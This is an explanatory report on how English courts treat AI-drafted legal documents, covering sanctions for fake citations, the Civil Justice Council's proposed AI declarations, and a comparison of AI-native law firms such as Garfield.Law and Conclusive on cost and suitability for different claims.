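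The engagement letter for a review should therefore state which version of the document the solicitor will read, what they will compare it with, whether they will look up the cited cases and whether they will advise on the merits or the next deadline. The client should then file exactly the version the solicitor returns. If the director uses a chatbot to tidy up the approved particulars, the solicitor has not approved the result. Ignoring a warning is also unwise. Minkin would have lost even if Landsberg had owed her a wider duty, because she had disregarded the same advice from her first solicitors.

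### *Ayinde* and the penalties for false citations

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision about his need for accommodation. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him, and a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, wrote his grounds of claim. She cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had to provide accommodation during a review, although the statute gave it a choice.

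The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. Forey drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it almost unchanged. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered her and the law centre each to pay the council £2,000, and the matter went to a special High Court hearing for enforcing lawyers' duties.

Forey denied using AI to prepare the grounds. The two judges concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt. But they decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered. They warned that this leniency was not a precedent. They referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. The solicitor had not known that the cases were fake, but he had done too little after the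 council's letter. The judges cleared the paralegal, who had followed the solicitor's instructions.

The second case at the same hearing is closer to Conclusive's business. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He researched the law himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on the results without checking them. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fakes was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. The High Court accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were fake, but referred him and his firm to the SRA because a solicitor may not rely on a client for the accuracy of citations. If Conclusive takes over a claim that the client began with a chatbot, it has to check every authority itself.

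The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research in professional work must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. In future cases, the court may ask whether the people who run a law firm took practical steps to prevent misuse. At Conclusive, the court would presumably start with Fitzgerald.

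| Sanction | When a court may use it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Seldom enough on its own | The lawyer |
| Wasted costs order | A lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused unnecessary costs | The lawyer |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites false cases | The lawyer |
| Striking out | The court needs to protect its process | The party whose case ends |
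| Contempt of court, with up to two years in prison | Someone knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it | Whoever was responsible |
| Referral to the police for perverting the course of justice | Deliberate deception in the most serious cases, which should be extremely rare | Whoever was responsible |

The choice depends partly on whether the person responsible promptly gives a full and truthful explanation. The law centre's reply to the council made its position much worse. A client who discovers a fake case in a document already at court should tell the firm the same day or, if no firm is on the record, the court and the opponent.

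Misused real cases can also lead to a referral, as they did for two solicitors in the April 2026 small claim about returned goods.

The most useful part of *Ayinde* for the review service may be a short passage about a barrister in the Al-Haroun case. He had seen the documents and advised against making the application, but had not pointed out the fake citations. The High Court did not refer him to his regulator because he had not put the material before the court and had apparently played no further part. It left open whether he should have commented on the citations. There was also a dispute about what he had advised, and no note to settle it.

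A Conclusive solicitor who reviews particulars and returns them is in a similar position, because the client files them. But the barrister advised against the application, while Dino reports that Conclusive's solicitor approves the document. A judge would probably be less forgiving of a solicitor who had approved a document citing a fake case, and the client would have a good argument that the review was negligent.

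### The Civil Justice Council's recommendations

The Civil Justice Council (CJC), a public body that advises on the civil courts, published its final report on AI and court documents on 29 October 2026. Sir Colin Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls (the most senior civil judge), led the working group. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group made 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction on whether AI has generated or influenced a document's substance.

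Lawyers would not have to declare that they had used AI for statements of case, skeleton arguments (written summaries of a party's legal argument) or other advocacy documents, and they generally would not have to name their tools. *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the exemption depends on the document bearing the name of a legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the group also decided against requiring parties to ask permission to use AI.

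The Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, gives the reasons for exempting lawyers. The group thought that it would soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, because suppliers were building it into ordinary legal software, and that a declaration might only lead to more questions and delay. Some American judges take the opposite view. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires lawyers to identify the tool, how they used it and which parts of a document it generated.

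Under the American approach, an opponent at least knows where to look for mistakes, but the declaration would soon be of little help if almost every document carried it. The CJC's approach relies more on the named lawyer having checked the document. The group knew its approach would cover firms like Conclusive, since its interim report discussed Garfield.Law.

None of the recommendations is yet a rule. The barrister John Keers wrote in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction* on 1 December 2026 that they were with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which drafts the court rules for England and Wales. The committee may reword the recommendations or reject parts of them. Until it acts, judges will continue to apply the existing rules and the duties described in *Ayinde*.

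### Letters, particulars and skeleton arguments

The recommendations don't cover the letter before claim, because the working group considered only documents created for a court. The letter also needs no statement of truth. A solicitor who sends one must still not mislead the recipient, since the SRA's duty covers "the court or others". The other side can also raise mistakes in the letter at trial. For example, if the workshop's letter gives one delivery date and its particulars another, the restaurant group's barrister can ask the director which is right. When the workshop sends a reviewed letter in its own name, the restaurant group will hold the workshop to the contents.

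The particulars of claim suit Conclusive's method well because AI can write the first draft, the solicitor can correct it, and the firm can put its name to the result without declaring that it used AI. The director still has to check the facts before anyone signs the statement of truth.

A skeleton argument carries the name of the advocate, who may be an outside barrister. Conclusive could not safely assume the barrister had checked the cases. Haringey Law Centre used to assume this, and its solicitor has since told his colleagues to check every citation a barrister gives them.

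### The witness statement

A witness statement is the document least suited to an AI first draft. A witness of fact (someone who gives evidence about what happened) would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. According to Legal Futures, the working group wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words. Some respondents to its consultation feared that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", Local Government Lawyer reports.

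The existing rules are consistent with this. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable, and should describe how it was prepared, for instance in a meeting or by telephone. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* discusses the stricter practice direction for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which also requires the witness's own words. The workshop's claim would probably be in the ordinary County Court, under the general rule.

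Suppose the joiner who supervised the work tells a solicitor, "I think we'd changed the glue by then. It looked all right to me, but I never tested it." The AI turns this into "We had changed the adhesive before production began. I was satisfied that the new adhesive was suitable." This version leaves out his doubt about the timing and the fact that he never tested the glue, which may be the most important thing he knows, although it reads better and invents no events. If he signs it, the group's barrister can expose the omission just by asking him about testing.

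The committee has not drafted the rule, so the table below is a prediction based on the recommended wording.

| Use of AI | Would it pass? |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a recorded interview word for word | Yes, if someone corrects the transcript |
| Correcting spelling or numbering the paragraphs | Yes |
| Sorting the workshop's emails by date before the interview | Probably, if the witness gives an account before seeing the result |
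| Suggesting interview questions | Uncertain, and leading questions would be the most dangerous |
| Comparing the finished statement with the delivery notes | Uncertain, if the witness changes an answer as a result |
| Turning the transcript into a first-person statement | Probably not |
| Making the answers clearer or more confident | No |
| Filling gaps in the witness's memory from other documents | No |

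The safest uses resemble those the Civil Justice Council called "administrative" in its interim report, such as transcription, formatting and correcting grammar. Carolino adds that the declaration would not ban any particular tool.

Conclusive could argue that using AI to turn a transcript into a statement should be acceptable too. The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself. Solicitors have always written statements from interview notes, and if every fact comes from the transcript and the witness reads the draft carefully, the AI may seem to have influenced only the form.

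The trouble is that somebody has to decide what to leave out. The joiner's example suggests that a witness reading a fluent draft is more likely to notice a false sentence than a missing one. The February proposals would also have ruled out AI that edited or rephrased a witness's evidence, according to Hogan Lovells' *Civil Justice Council consults on new rules governing the use of AI*. The later word "influenced" is at least as broad in ordinary English. A cautious firm would have a solicitor write the statement from the transcript and keep the recording.

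It is less clear whether AI may be used for checking. A solicitor who notices that the joiner's date contradicts the delivery note may properly ask him about it. If software notices the contradiction and the solicitor asks the same neutral question, the evidence should be no less reliable. On a literal reading, though, the AI has influenced the answer. The committee could avoid much argument by giving examples.

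Neither Legal Futures nor Dino reports how Conclusive prepares witness statements. If its AI also writes the first drafts of these, the firm would have to change its method under the recommended rule, and would be wise to do so now. The reported price for a typical intermediate track case covers two statements, so extra drafting by a solicitor would reduce the firm's profit on work it has already priced.

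The February proposal would have made the litigator give the declaration. Under the final recommendation, the joiner, as the witness, would give it, but he cannot know what software the solicitor's office used. Before he signs, the firm should tell him in writing what software it used and for what.

### The expert's report

An expert could use AI to produce substantive content, but would have to disclose it in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, urged experts at a conference to start disclosing immediately rather than wait for the rule. She expects the declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate for it, and in exceptional cases the name of the tool. She thinks the main danger is that experts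 will hand their judgement to an AI agent.

In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, an independent social worker instructed as an expert used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of possible kinship carers and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give that evidence considerable weight. A civil judge could treat a furniture expert's report the same way. The side it favoured would then lose its best evidence, probably too late to replace it.

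Conclusive's AI can reasonably help draft the letter of instruction, which lists the questions for the expert and encloses the documents, but it should have no part in the expert's opinion. Smith advised experts to discuss any planned use of AI with the solicitors instructing them. A client running the case alone has to raise the subject with the expert before the expert starts work.

### Clients who file their own documents

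The working group's remit covered lawyers and experts, not litigants in person. The Civil Justice Council explained in February that litigants in person are harder to regulate because they have no professional regulator, many do not know that chatbots make things up, and a strict rule could discourage people who have no other source of help. A declaration might at least alert the judge to possible errors, but litigants could ignore it. The final report called only for urgent work on guidance.

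Birss has suggested a strict page limit for litigants in person when they outline their cases, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* reports (Rose, 2026). The limit would help judges who are struggling with AI-drafted claims. It might also make Conclusive's reviews cheaper, since the firm charges by length.

The High Court collected several earlier examples in *Ayinde*:

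- In *Harber* (2023), a taxpayer gave a tribunal nine supposed decisions that a friend had supplied, and none was genuine.
- In *Olsen* (2025), two people appealing without a lawyer cited a fake Court of Appeal decision. The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to begin contempt proceedings, because he doubted that anyone could prove they had known.
- In *Zzaman* (2025), the cases were real but did not support the taxpayer's argument.
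- In *Bandla* (2025), a former solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 cases that did not exist, and the judge struck out his grounds of appeal. He denied having used AI.

These decisions suggest that judges are patient with confused litigants but much less patient with people who should know better. The workshop's director still has reason to be careful. A litigant in person has no regulator and cannot be the target of a wasted costs order, but the judge can still make an ordinary costs order, strike out the claim or start contempt proceedings, all of which fall directly on the client.

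Northern Ireland's practice direction, which takes effect on 6 January 2027, applies the same duties to everyone. Anyone who relies on AI-assisted material must first verify it independently, and a check by another AI system is not enough. Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI* lists the possible penalties, including rejection of the document and an order for costs. Keers welcomes much of the direction but worries that litigants in person will have the same duties as lawyers without the same means of meeting them.

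If England and Wales adopted a rule similar to the Northern Irish direction, Conclusive's review could be one of those means, though only the solicitor's reading would count as a human check, not the software's. The workshop would still be responsible for the document, because the direction makes whoever signs, files or relies on a document responsible for it.

For now, a client who buys only a review may not qualify for the CJC's exemption for particulars. The exemption depends on a named lawyer taking responsibility, and a solicitor who returns a document for the client to file may not agree to be named. It is also unclear whether the declaration for witnesses would apply to the director's own statement in a case without lawyers. The director would be a witness of fact, but the working group left litigants' use of AI for later. Until the committee decides, the safest course is for the director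 to write that statement without a chatbot.

A judge may ask about the particulars too. Guidance issued to judges in October 2025 encourages them to ask litigants in person whether they used a chatbot and what checks they made. The director should be able to answer that a chatbot wrote the first draft, that a solicitor reviewed it on a particular date, and that the director then opened each cited case on the free National Archives website. The director need not hand over the solicitor's comments, which are normally privileged, and the workshop should take advice before showing them to anyone.

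## Comparing the firm with other ways to bring a claim

The workshop's director could also file the chatbot's draft without showing it to a lawyer. For a debt of up to £10,000, the director could use Garfield.Law, an AI-driven firm that the SRA authorised in 2025. Conventional solicitors will take on a claim of any size.

| | Chatbot alone | Garfield.Law | Conventional solicitor | Conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
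| Work covered | Drafts and general answers | Debt claims, from first reminder to trial papers | Any civil claim | Civil and commercial claims, single documents and reviews |
| Size of claim | Any | Up to £10,000 | Any | Mainly up to £100,000 |
| Who does the work | The client and the chatbot | Software, with the client approving each step | Solicitors and their staff, often with AI | AI drafts and a solicitor corrects |
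| Regulated as a law firm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to press reports |
| Price | Free, or a subscription | From £2 | From about £90 for a simple letter to tens of thousands of pounds for a trial | From £795 for a letter; £12,265 for a typical intermediate track case |
| Results so far | Nobody counts them | One reported trial win and over £500,000 "recovered or resolved", on the firm's own figures | Firms seldom publish them | None published |

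The last row is little help in choosing, because Conclusive has only just opened and is very unlikely to have taken a claim to trial yet. A conventional solicitor can at least describe similar cases from past years.

### Using a chatbot and no lawyer

Claimants don't need a lawyer. The government's guide *Make a court claim for money* explains how to apply online or by post, and says the court may organise free mediation. The Small Business Commissioner's *Legal action you can take* warns that a winner will not usually get legal fees back. This is true of small claims, and is a good reason to bring them without a lawyer.

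A chatbot can explain the procedure and write a presentable letter. But the quality of its answers depends on the facts it receives, and people tend to leave them out. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review by Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University for the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity. Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool running on GPT-4. Users gave no factual context in 70% of the queries. About a third of the queries asked what to do, which is hard to answer without knowing what happened.

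Suppose the director asks whether a customer may refuse to pay for faulty chairs. The chatbot could give a good summary of the law on quality. The advice might change if the terms of sale forbid deductions, or if the workshop had switched glue, but the director may not realise that either fact matters. Today's models are better than GPT-4 at prompting users for missing information, so the 70% figure probably overstates the problem. But they still cannot prompt the director for a document when nothing in the conversation suggests it exists. An experienced solicitor can often ask for it on an opening call, because disputes over goods tend to involve the same few documents.

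Some people do well without a lawyer. An anonymous commenter on Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* described using ChatGPT to wear down a rival company that had accused their start-up of copyright infringement. It took the start-up 12 to 24 hours. Nobody has checked the story, and people who lost a case using a chatbot are less likely to post about it.

### Garfield's service and its first trial

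Garfield avoids the problem of missing facts by accepting only disputes over unpaid invoices. The user uploads the invoice and any contract. According to Legal Futures, the software checks whether the claim is too old to bring and uses company records to check whether the debtor is solvent. The user then chooses between a polite reminder and a letter before action, which identifies Garfield as an AI service. If the debtor replies, the user answers questions about the reasons given and Garfield drafts a response. Garfield can then issue the claim, apply for judgment if the debtor ignores it, or respond to a defence and prepare the papers for trial.

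Garfield charges £2 for a reminder and £7.50 for a letter before action, excluding VAT, according to its listing in the accounting company Xero's app store (Xero, *Garfield*, 2026). The service is open only to businesses operating in England and Wales. It charges £50 to file a claim, according to *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026).

Philip Young, the co-founder, told Thomas that Garfield combines a language model with a "deterministic expert system", which has overall control. In other words, fixed rules determine the next procedural step and the language model writes the text. This works well for small debts, where there are few steps and most of the facts are on the invoice.

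In 2026 Garfield won its first contested trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, was claiming £7,000 from a hospitality business, which counterclaimed. The Lawyer Portal (2026) reports that the original debt was about £5,000, with interest making up the rest, and that the counterclaim was for £1,500. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

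Reports differ on the date of the hearing. The Lawyer Portal gives 22 June, while Owens, in an article published that day, dates it to both 22 June and the previous month. Legal Cheek reports that the judge reserved judgment, meaning she gave her decision later, so the hearing and the decision may have been in different months.

The software did most of the preparation. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists a letter before claim, the particulars of claim, the response to the counterclaim, the directions questionnaire, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Taquidir supplied the facts and approved each step. She decided not to represent herself, so Young asked a barristers' chambers he knew for names, and she chose Dominic Li, who argued the case. The other side had a solicitor and a barrister.

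Accounts differ on whether a lawyer checked the documents before Li saw them. Owens writes that Garfield prepared them without any human lawyer's involvement. But Young had told Thomas in April that a lawyer checks documents written by the language model before they go out, and *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) describes Young himself as reviewing AI-generated content. Somebody at the firm probably at least looked at Taquidir's papers.

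Young thinks this checking may not be needed for much longer. He told Thomas that lawyers rarely change Garfield's work, and that the "human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Fitzgerald, by contrast, is selling human checking as a benefit. Young may be right about letters chasing unpaid invoices, which hardly vary. But a low rate of corrections can also mean that the checker has stopped looking closely, and Garfield has not published an error rate that would show whether this is happening.

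The much-quoted price of about £400 also excludes court fees. The Lawyer Portal says that Taquidir paid it "plus disbursements", which include £455 to issue the claim and £345 for the hearing. That brings the total to about £1,200 before Li's fee, which nobody has reported. The winner of a small claim normally gets the court fees back from the loser, but not the cost of a barrister.

It is hard to say how much the software contributed to the win. Li said that the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, so the judge had to decide whom to believe after hearing the witnesses questioned. He called Garfield's documents "more than sufficient" and said that the advocacy remained essential. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment has not been published. Garfield's documents did at least withstand scrutiny by opposing lawyers and a judge, and Conclusive cannot yet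 show the same for its own. But Garfield may have to change how it prepares witness statements if the declaration recommended by the Civil Justice Council becomes a rule for small claims.

Beyond that trial, Garfield reports that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them in just over a year, or roughly £830 per claim started. Owens says almost all settled before a hearing. The firm has not said how many users gave up or accepted less than they were owed, and "resolved" could include both. Some debtors would also have paid after any formal letter. The three reviews in Xero's app store all give Garfield five stars, but one appears under the name Philip Young.

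### LawFairy and Kyra Law

Wooff sorts AI-native firms into four types, ranging from services that work like software to partnerships in which AI replaces junior lawyers. Two firms outside litigation show that a client can learn little from the term "AI-native" about a firm's technology or who regulates it.

LawFairy (2026), the immigration service, announced its authorisation on 24 February. Its founder, Panasar, prefers not to call the system AI. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that he coded the immigration rules as a series of decisions, so that the same facts always produce the same result. He updates the code when the law changes. An eligibility report costs £149.

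LawFairy reported its first completed consumer case in November. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reports that a Swiss national called "Tony" went to LawFairy after an adviser had prepared his visa application under the wrong category, and the software identified the right one. Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a consultant solicitor at another firm, then found further problems and took the corrected application through to approval in September, finishing the job much as Li did for Taquidir.

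A system of fixed rules suits questions such as whether an applicant has lived in the country for long enough. Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association warned in Thomas's article that such a system may miss an exception its rules do not cover. A system of this kind could not settle the workshop's dispute, which depends on evidence about the joints.

Kyra Law uses generative AI for start-ups' contracts and funding rounds. It sounds very like Conclusive in that it charges fixed fees and solicitors with practising certificates sign off all its advice, as Artificial Lawyer's *We Use AI, But We Pass on the Savings* (2026) reports. But Rose (2026), in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*, reported on 27 November that Kyra was not regulated at the time. It had taken on more than 150 clients since April.

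Kyra can do this lawfully because drafting a shareholders' agreement or advising on a supplier's contract is not normally a reserved legal activity. The law protects the title "solicitor" but not the phrase "law firm", and since 2019 the SRA has let solicitors in businesses it does not regulate do unreserved work for the public. Kyra's solicitors must still follow the SRA's code as individuals, but the SRA does not require the business to carry insurance, so a client should ask what cover, if any, it has.

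F4 Fund's *AI-powered, human led Kyra Law is a commercial law firm* lists litigation among the things Kyra does not do "yet". Kyra could probably write the workshop's letter before claim now, but it would need authorisation to issue and run the claim.

Some investors expect the approach to spread. Alecto, which handles the legal side of house sales, raised £15m in seed funding in November, although it made only 23 applications about registered land in October, compared with 10,396 by one established competitor (Rose, 2026, *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*).

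### What AI adds to an old model

Solicitors were checking other people's drafts long before AI, usually those of trainees and paralegals. Fixed-fee help for people running their own cases also predates generative AI. Legal Futures' *New practice offers fixed-fee support packages* describes one earlier provider, Towers Legal in Harrogate. Clients could hand over the whole case, or run it themselves with a preliminary opinion, training for their staff and a set number of hours of a lawyer's time.

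For a small claim, Towers charged £650 for up to two hours of that time and £2,500 for up to 35, or about £71 an hour if the client used all 35. For a claim of £500,000 to £1 million, 100 hours cost £16,800. Towers also promised not to charge for dealing with a call or email if the firm took more than 24 hours to respond. Conclusive's reported terms include no such guarantee, though its one-day target for reviews serves a similar purpose.

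What AI may change is the cost and speed of the first draft. The effect on the whole bill depends on how much of the work is drafting:

saving = d × (1 − r) − k

Here d is drafting's share of the solicitor's time, r is the fraction of drafting time that remains when AI is used, and k is the extra time spent checking the AI, as a share of the original total. If drafting takes 40% of the time, AI removes 90% of that drafting time, and checking adds 10% of the original total, the saving is 26%. Solicitor's fees are only half of the workshop's own spending on a £60,000 claim, so its total would fall by about 13%.

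Conclusive's price of £12,265 is nearly 60% below the £29,640 that 120 hours would cost at the guideline rate. AI could explain the whole gap only if drafting took up about two-thirds of the solicitor's time, even assuming that checking the AI's drafts added no time. Lower overheads, a smaller profit or a narrower definition of the work probably explain some of the gap, and a client would want to know which.

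The time saved is easier to see. Joey Irwin, Kyra's co-founder, told Rose that other firms had quoted a client £30,000 and eight weeks for a funding round, while Kyra quoted £10,000 and could meet a deadline at the end of the month. This is one example chosen by the seller, but it is plausible that Kyra saves time. Litigation gains less because the opponent still has its time to reply and the court still has to find a date. Owens reports that a document review at the Canadian firm McCarthy Tétrault took one hour where it would once have taken six, but that the work now waits for a senior lawyer's approval. Conclusive has three known lawyers, so it could face the same delay quite soon if it attracts many clients.

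### Choosing for three different claims

Suppose a café admits that it owes the workshop £4,000 for tables but does not pay. The court fee is £205 whoever prepares the claim, and the workshop pays nothing more if it does the work itself. Garfield would charge about £70 including VAT for a reminder, a letter and the filing. One conventional firm's price list, *Debt recovery* (2026), lists £90 for the letter and £300 for the claim, both including VAT. QualitySolicitors' *Debt recovery* lists £360 for a claim of this size.

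The price of a letter alone varies widely. Herrington Carmichael's *Debt Recovery Pricing Guide June 2026* (2026) lists one at £240 including VAT, while Harbottle & Lewis (2025), a commercial firm, expected to charge £1,700 to £5,500 plus VAT to review the documents and write one. Conclusive's cheapest reported letter, at £795, would cost a fifth of the debt and is part of a package for larger claims.

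Garfield is the best choice for most businesses. It costs little more than doing the work alone, keeps track of the steps and can continue if the café complains about the tables. Both conventional price lists stop applying once the debtor disputes the claim. A director who is comfortable with online forms could reasonably do the work alone and save the £70. A private individual cannot use Garfield, but could get advice from people through Which?'s *Going to small claims court*, a membership service that costs £99 a year.

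**The £60,000 dispute about the chairs** is far above Garfield's limit, and Young told Legal Futures that people will want human lawyers in the higher tracks. The workshop could save Conclusive's fee by running the case with a chatbot and hiring the barrister and expert itself. But it would owe the group just as much if it lost, and could recover less if it won. If the workshop had a 50% chance of winning alone, Conclusive would pay for itself, on average, by raising that to about 55%. Pleading the no-deductions clause properly, or avoiding one missed deadline, could easily make that much difference.

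A conventional solicitor is a closer rival. Irwin Mitchell's *Commercial Debt Recovery (up to £100,000)* prices disputed debts by the hour, and its standard case assumes no counterclaim. If the workshop had a 50% chance of winning with Conclusive, an hourly firm that spent 120 hours on the claim would have to raise that chance to between 56% and 63% to justify its higher bill. The exact figure depends on whether a winner may keep fixed costs that exceed its own lawyer's fee. A specialist in defective goods might well make that much difference, but a general litigator probably would not.

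Conclusive therefore suits this claim best, provided that the register shows it is authorised and a named solicitor has handled disputes with expert evidence. The workshop should buy the letter first and get a conventional quote while it waits for the reply. Choosing a conventional firm would not remove the risk of AI errors, so the questions about checking are worth asking any solicitor. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes how Pinsent Masons, a large established firm, misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) by relying on AI search results, and then referred itself to the SRA.

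Suppose a food company sues an engineering firm for £300,000 over a packing line that never reached the promised speed. Each side has an engineer to explain why and an accountant to estimate the lost profit, and the experts disagree on nearly everything. The claim belongs on the multi-track, where Conclusive publishes no price and fixed recoverable costs do not apply.

If each side spent £150,000 and the winner recovered 70% of its costs, the difference between winning and losing would be £510,000. A firm that charged £30,000 less would leave the client worse off on average if it reduced the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Much of the work is choosing the experts, testing their assumptions and deciding which of them a judge will believe. A quick first draft helps little with these tasks.

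The company should choose a conventional firm with a team that has taken similar cases to trial. Daniel Lundqvist, also of the International Bar Association, predicts in Thomas's article that AI providers will handle routine work and specialist firms will handle complex disputes. The company can still ask for a fixed price for each stage, and it should expect the firm to use AI on the thousands of emails that both sides will disclose.

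### Whether AI widens access to justice

Young told Legal Futures that without Garfield, Taquidir's case "would not have existed", because she could not afford lawyers. The arithmetic supports him. The loser of a small claim does not normally pay the winner's legal costs, so whether it is worth suing depends largely on what the claimant has to spend. If the claimant pays Garfield £400, plus £800 in court fees, and uses no barrister, a £7,000 claim breaks even at a 15% chance of winning. The Lawyer Portal puts a solicitor's usual charge for preparing a disputed claim of this kind at around £2,500, which raises the break-even chance to 42%. If the disputed debt were only £1,000, the solicitor's fee would exceed it.

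Cheaper drafting has much less effect on the £60,000 claim, where the opponent's costs are the main deterrent. If AI does bring more people to court, the increase will probably come first in claims for small debts, which Conclusive's published packages do not cover.

It is unclear whether this is happening on any scale. Garfield's 600 claims are few compared with the 1.8 million small businesses that the Legal Services Board's researchers estimated had a legal issue in a single year. LawFairy has reported one completed consumer case. Sargeant looked at 45 AI tools in the justice system and found public evaluation data for only seven. Many suppliers made claims about speed, satisfaction or better access without publishing how they had measured them. According to Jones, Sargeant's main finding is that evaluations have not measured the outcomes that matter most to the people the system serves,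 such as whether they understood what was happening and whether the process was fair.

More claims do not necessarily mean more justice, either. Taquidir's opponent had to pay for a solicitor and a barrister. Young counts that as new work for lawyers, but a defendant with a good case would see it as a cost of cheap litigation. Young also argues that defendants benefit from receiving properly prepared claims instead of muddled ones, which is plausible but equally unmeasured.

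A useful study would follow businesses with similar unpaid invoices, offer a randomly chosen half an AI service, and compare how much each group had recovered after costs a year later. It would also have to count the alleged debtors who paid money they did not owe because defending the claim would have cost more.
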